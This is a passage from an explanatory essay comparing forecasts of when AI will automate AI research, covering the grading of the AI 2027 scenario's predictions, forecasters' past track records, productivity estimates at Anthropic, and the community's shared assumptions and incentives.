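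Judging by his other forecasts, Greenblatt would give METR's event a probability of about 10%. This is his 19% for parity by the end of 2027, multiplied by about one half for four or five years of progress in the following year. It is closer to the superforecasters' 8% than to the experts' 20%. His actual answer might be higher, because METR compares progress with the years 2018 to 2024, and he thinks AI has advanced faster since then. METR's question also allows for a speed-up from chips or partial automation.

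### Why the forecasters disagree

Their dates depend heavily on whether AI that is good at engineering will also acquire research taste. Greenblatt told Patel that AI can already match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but that mediocre researchers aren't very helpful in this field. He is optimistic partly because he struggles to name any kind of work, even work that is hard to check, in which models haven't improved a lot since GPT-4. That is some evidence that skills carry over, but GPT-4 was so far below professionals at many of these tasks that a model could improve enormously and still be no better than a mediocre researcher.

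People who agree about 2028 can still disagree about how much a shortage of compute would limit progress, because that question mainly affects the second step.

Forecasters also disagree about how much AI already helps, and several extrapolate from that. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean 8 times as much research. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line of code was as useful as before 2025 and tried several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. If AI uses more lines than a person for the same job, the true gain is smaller. The estimate is Kwa's own, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

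Greenblatt's estimate for Anthropic was 1.55 times, and the company's staff reported 4 times. Those two estimates and Kwa's describe the same company within a few months of each other, but they don't all measure quite the same thing. A forecaster who trusts the staff's estimate will think automation is much closer than one who trusts Greenblatt's.

### How *AI 2027* has fared so far

*AI 2027* contains many dated predictions, so its writers can check them one at a time. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they compared the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. A score of 50% means that something moved half as fast as they had predicted. The overall score was about 65%. These were some of the results:

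| Measure | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Length of programming tasks AI completes 80% of the time | A central path from the 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

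The last result would look worse against the graph the project originally published, which contained an error and showed faster growth. Actual growth was 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed.

The overall score also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The project averaged across categories of predictions because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about compute and would otherwise have dominated the score. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%.

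The category with the lowest score, 17%, was how much AI speeds up software research. One of the scenario's writers said in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the period. Their original starting estimate was too high, so the low score is weaker evidence about how fast the speed-up has grown.

In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the overall score to 70–90%. Some of the increase may have come from removing the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the grading. One of these predicted a 13-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual gain was 2.5 points.

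Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions for 2025 held up, such as useful but unreliable agents and rapid growth in AI programming. It gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but the project team now thinks the real lead was two months at most. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its main AI projects by mid-2026, and there is no sign of that.

Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A score of 70–90% therefore suggests that Kokotajlo expected progress somewhat too early, and it fits Lifland's later dates better. But everything graded so far comes before the scenario's central prediction, the rapid rise from automated programming to superintelligence. That prediction could be completely wrong even if the scenario was right about revenue and benchmarks in 2025.

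Kokotajlo also uses the score to make forecasts. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%. He moved his forecast one month earlier as a result. However, according to the first grading, growth in chips and research staff will probably slow. Allowing for this moved the start of the rapid phase from late 2027 to mid-2028.

### The forecasters' earlier predictions

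Kokotajlo's reputation comes mainly from his 2021 blog post about the years to 2026. Scott Alexander lists the post's successes and mistakes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. Alexander isn't a neutral judge, because he helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*.

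Cotra came third out of 421 people in the survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI analysed, but her 2020 forecast did worse. According to a review by Alexander, which a reader quoted under the forum version of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, she was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, which she had said was the input she was least sure of, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, improving by 30% a year multiplies efficiency by less than 4, while improving by 200% a year multiplies it by more than 240.

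Forethought's forecast depends on similarly uncertain inputs. A reader of the forum version of Forethought's paper objected that its 40 pages of economic models and simulations didn't make clear enough how crude the estimates were.

Greenblatt's recent errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. In late 2025 he wrote on Redwood Research's blog that by early 2027 AI might make research engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast. After Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, he estimated that they were already about 1.75 times as fast. He had also underestimated how well AI would do on easily checked programming tasks.

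Good predictions about the next year don't show who is right about automated research. In Epoch AI's analysis, people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 predicted the next year about as accurately as people who expected this later. Lifland's first place in RAND's forecasting programme is evidence of general forecasting skill, but nobody has a record of predicting an event like full automation.

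Some bold predictions by company leaders and AI enthusiasts have failed. *2025 in AI predictions* gives a rating of mostly false to Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. It also lists Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in 2025. None did, but events with a 60% probability should fail to happen 40% of the time, so one miss is weak evidence against a forecaster.

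The same will be true of Clark's 60%. Suppose he and Greenblatt had forecast exactly the same event, and a reader trusts them equally. If it happens by the end of 2028, she should raise her trust in Clark from 50% to about 70% (0.60 ÷ 0.86). If it doesn't, she should lower it to about 35% (0.40 ÷ 1.14).

Some forecasts will be easier to judge, such as Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt expects that prediction to be clearly wrong by mid-2027.

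### Who publishes forecasts, and why

Published figures come disproportionately from people who take the prospect of automated AI research seriously, because those who think it is decades away have little reason to calculate its probability for 2028. The survey that Epoch AI analysed has a similar bias, since its organisers recruited mainly through X and an AI newsletter. Three-quarters of the participants gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

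People who study a subject closely may also know more about it. The participants in that survey gave early dates, but their enthusiasm about AI did not make them too optimistic about everything. Their median forecast for AI companies' revenue was $16 billion, and the actual figure was about $30 billion.

The forecasters also form a small community. Greenblatt, Thomas Larsen and Peter Wildeford helped write CSET's workshop report on automated AI research. Larsen also helped write *AI 2027*, and Wildeford came 14th in the survey. Epoch AI wrote its analysis of that survey with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which Lifland co-founded. Clark cites Cotra's forecast and thanks Chris Painter of METR for comments on his essay. If they share a mistaken assumption, for example about how far programming skill carries over to research, it could affect all their dates.

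But the community also finds its own mistakes. Outside critics prompted corrections that moved the AI Futures Project's dates back by years, and Kwa built METR's simple model partly because he found the project's model too complicated. Members also still disagree despite talking to each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together closely, but their medians for automated programming are two years apart.

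AI company employees have a financial reason to believe in rapid progress. A commenter on the forum version of Redwood Research's post about Anthropic's productivity survey argued that AI researchers have stronger incentives than ordinary programmers to think their own model is exceptional, and added that very smart people at AI companies have long reported that the next model feels like a huge change.

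This is a good reason to discount the staff's fourfold estimate, which outsiders can't check. It is a weaker reason to discount Clark's 60%, since Kokotajlo no longer works for an AI company and has a similarly early date. Early dates can also benefit a safety organisation by making its work look more urgent. Even so, in 2025 both Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project moved their dates later.

Companies can also gain by making AI progress look slow. When Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models, it might have to take costly precautions if it found that AI had greatly accelerated research. That is a reason to be wary of its estimate that doubling the pace of AI progress would take a 40-fold productivity gain, even though the estimate points towards slower progress.
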